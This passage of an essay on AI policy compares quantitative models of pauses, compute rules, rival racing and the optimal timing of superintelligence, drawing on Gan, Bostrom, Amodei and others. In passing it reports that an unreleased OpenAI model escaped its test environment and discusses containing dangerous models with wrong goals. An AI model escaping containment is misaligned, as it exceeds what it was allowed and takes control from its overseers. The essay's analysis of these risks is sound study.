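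The outcome also depends heavily on what a developer does with the idle chips. Gan adds a rival that is six months behind, does not slow down, and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world under several policies that bind only the leader. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. The last column assumes that the danger continues until both have finished.

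| Policy in the leading country | First to finish ends the danger | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| Cap on monthly danger | 97% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, idle chips serve customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, idle chips do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

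Without a rival, the cap lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68 percent. With a rival, both policies raise the global risk because they slow the leader mainly near the end. The rival, which knows less about safety, then nearly catches up while both countries have extremely capable models. Its contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the cap and 36 under the rule about older models.

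Amodei's proposed waiting period is also a rule about older models. Gan's result is a reason to worry about a long wait that binds only American companies, but it doesn't show that 60 days would do harm. The result also depends on the assumption in the middle column. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the cap makes no difference and the rule about older models helps slightly, but almost nothing the leader does alone helps much.

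### How much time would be enough

Amodei hopes for one or two extra years, the AI Futures Project hopes for many, and MIRI hopes for a halt until alignment is solved. In his second essay, Amodei writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Lifland replies that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

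The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also wants development to stop. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50. After Anthropic promised a 14-day wait before using new models for research, he changed the figure to 85.

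Gan's equation helps to show what the disagreement is about. If each year of research removes the same share of the remaining risk, the extra time needed depends on the initial risk, the risk one would accept, and how productive safety research is.

| Risk without delay | Acceptable risk | Extra time at Gan's productivity | Extra time at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 1.0 year | 3.9 years |
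| 25% | 1% | 3.2 years | 13 years |
| 75% | 10% | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 75% | 1% | 4.8 years | 19 years |

The table leaves out the danger from models in use during the wait, which could itself exceed 1 percent.

In the first row, one or two years are enough if research is as productive as Gan assumes. Getting from 25 percent to 1 percent in two years would require research to be about 1.6 times as productive as that. This is possible, and Amodei has reason to expect it, since there is now much more to study. The AI Futures Project's estimate of "many years" follows from a higher starting risk, slower research or both. In its own example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk.

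MIRI's position doesn't fit the table, because the table is based on an assumption of steady progress. If alignment requires an idea that nobody has had yet, years of ordinary research may remove little danger, and nobody can say in advance how many years to wait. In that case, ending a halt when researchers meet a condition makes more sense than ending it on a set date, but the halt may then never end.

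Häggström's metaphor depends on the same question. Slowing down in fog helps a driver only if they can see a few meters ahead. Amodei believes that researchers can see some way ahead, but Häggström does not.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure aging and disease, each year of delay would lead to many deaths that it could have prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today.

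Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it is built successfully, because everyone would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the alternative is never to build it, launching it now would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33 percent.

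Waiting can do better than either extreme, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and g is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
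|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits occur when research reduces the danger slowly but meaningfully. Very fast research soon removes the danger, while very slow research reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur while waiting. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. Better health and happiness after superintelligence would shorten the waits again. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason than others to want an early launch.

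Bostrom also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished AI to study. In one set of scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. In many cases it is worth speeding up to finish the AI sooner and then pausing, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause often lasts between four months and a year and a half.

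Much of this depends on counting only living people. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would compare AI risk with other threats to the species, not with ordinary deaths. If those threats amount to 0.1 percent a year, and AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that person should wait about 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work and says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

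Even for people alive today, the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that 2.5 percent of people die in the first year. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites amount to only about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year, because most people alive now are far from old age. At that rate, the formula's best time to launch is when the risk falls to 6 percent rather than 19, and the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

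Bostrom and Gan also disagree about pausing late. In Bostrom's scenario, a late pause carries little risk because the finished AI threatens nobody until its launch, whereas in Gan's, a nearly finished model is extremely dangerous even if it is never launched. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment last summer, which is evidence that a model can cause harm before launch, though not that the danger is as great as Gan assumes. A late pause is a good plan only if developers can contain the model they are studying.

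### Objections to delay and the replies to them

Larsen and colleagues expect a limit on pretraining loss to create an "overhang" of unused chips and ideas. A pause could also create one, and AI would then improve more abruptly than if nobody had paused. In Gan's scenario, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months takes 11 after a one-year pause and six and a half after a two-year pause. The one-year pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months.

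Gan replies in the second paper that after a year's pause, a developer would have four times as many chips, so it could repeat the original 18-month path using one eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety and customers. An overhang makes progress abrupt only if governments lift every limit at once. To avoid that, they would have to keep restricting research throughout the takeoff. This is harder than enforcing a pause because inspectors would have to measure how much research a company does, not just check whether it does any. Davidson's freeze on new data centers would avoid an overhang in chips.

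Another objection is that a careful developer who slows down hands the lead to a careless one. In Gan's model, the leader can pause for 12 months before the rival catches up. The objection is a good argument against long pauses by one country, but not against pauses shorter than its lead. Bostrom finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The leader can also lengthen its lead by guarding its discoveries. If the rival learned from the leader at half the rate, Gan's leader could pause for 15 months, and the global risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent.

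Delay would also leave people exposed to dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce total risk when AI is the largest part of it and to increase total risk when it is not. The effect also depends on how fast safety research lowers AI risk. If that risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth in a year, a year's delay improves the odds of surviving AI from 80 to 82 percent. To cancel that gain, other dangers would have to pose a risk to humanity's survival of about 2.5 percent a year, far more than most people who study them believe. But once AI risk is down to 1 percent, another year lowers that risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and other dangers could easily outweigh the gain. Existing AI may add to those dangers, for instance by helping terrorists make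 biological weapons.

Finally, an agreement that collapses early could still achieve most of its purpose, because the knowledge gained from safety research remains. In Gan's model, if both countries pause for a year and use the idle chips for safety research, the global risk falls from 80 to 27 percent, even though they then race with all the chips they have accumulated. A two-year pause lowers it to 7 percent and a three-year pause to 2.3 percent, so one year provides most of the reduction that three would. These figures assume that both countries comply until the collapse and that the first to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, even a two-year pause leaves a 79 percent risk. A collapse could also lead to accusations and war, which the model leaves out.

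Some delays would do harm because of how governments designed them, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people less willing to accept another when it was needed. An exemption for national security could move the work to the military, where outsiders would see less of it. These are reasons to choose the timing and scope of a pause carefully, and they count most against a broad ban that exempts the armed forces.

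### Changing the outcome without changing the date

"Differential technological development" means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that endanger them. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and Drexler's call for selective delay while democracies built defenses was an early version of the idea. The order in which technologies arrive matters because, for example, a vaccine is much more useful before an epidemic than after it, even if the epidemic begins on the same day in both cases.

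Suppose a developer in Gan's scenario spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on serving customers. A law then requires it to spend 25 percent on safety and take the difference from the customers' share. Capability research continues as before, so AI that beats top experts still arrives in month 18.

Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. Five times the compute therefore makes learning 1.62 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √5). By month 18, safety knowledge is 2.51 instead of 1.55, which makes the last model 38 percent as dangerous as it would otherwise be. Over the whole takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 46 percent without any delay. If a rival is racing, it falls from 80 to 57 percent.

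Customers would lose almost half of their compute, so companies would resist the law. They might also label capability research as safety research, a problem that proposals to cap research compute also face. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the rival's AI brings the global risk back to 99 percent. Sharing safety research would reduce that risk. When the leader in Gan's model pauses for a year and the rival adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the risk in this pessimistic case falls from 94 to 47 percent. A leader could therefore share its methods for making AI safe and keep secret those for making it more capable, although many discoveries do both.

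The number of projects affects the outcome too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in one country. Each gains customers by finishing first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk. Under a common rule that maximized their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4 percent. One company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Adding companies makes each one race harder.

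This gain comes from slower development, so the date changes as well. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the assumed speed, so the model illustrates an explanation for their racing without testing it. A single national project would also end the contest between companies, but it would still face foreign rivals. It would also give very few people control of the technology, which is why Barnett and Scher associate such a project with lasting authoritarian rule. A common rule for several companies avoids that concentration of power. Companies could also all publish their discoveries immediately, so that none could get ahead. Gan finds that this would slow them to the coordinated pace, but foreign developers would read the same publications.

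Whether the last steps should be gradual depends on when safety research is most useful. If the arrival date is fixed, a gradual path means people live with highly capable models for longer, which adds danger but gives researchers more time to study them. An abrupt path leaves very little time with strong models. Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally useful at every stage, which favors keeping the dangerous period short. Bostrom assumes that research is most useful once the finished AI exists, which favors reaching that stage early and then waiting. Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports Bostrom, but the benefit again depends on keeping a strong model contained.

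Developers could also use each new model for defense before they release it for other uses. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending people against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. A company might, for example, give its new model to the maintainers of important software so that they could repair flaws before criminals had a model able to find them. This needs only a short head start, and it can work even if the technology spreads as soon as it otherwise would. It is most useful against human attackers. If the new model itself has the wrong goals, having it repair the world's software could make matters worse, so alignment research still has to come first.
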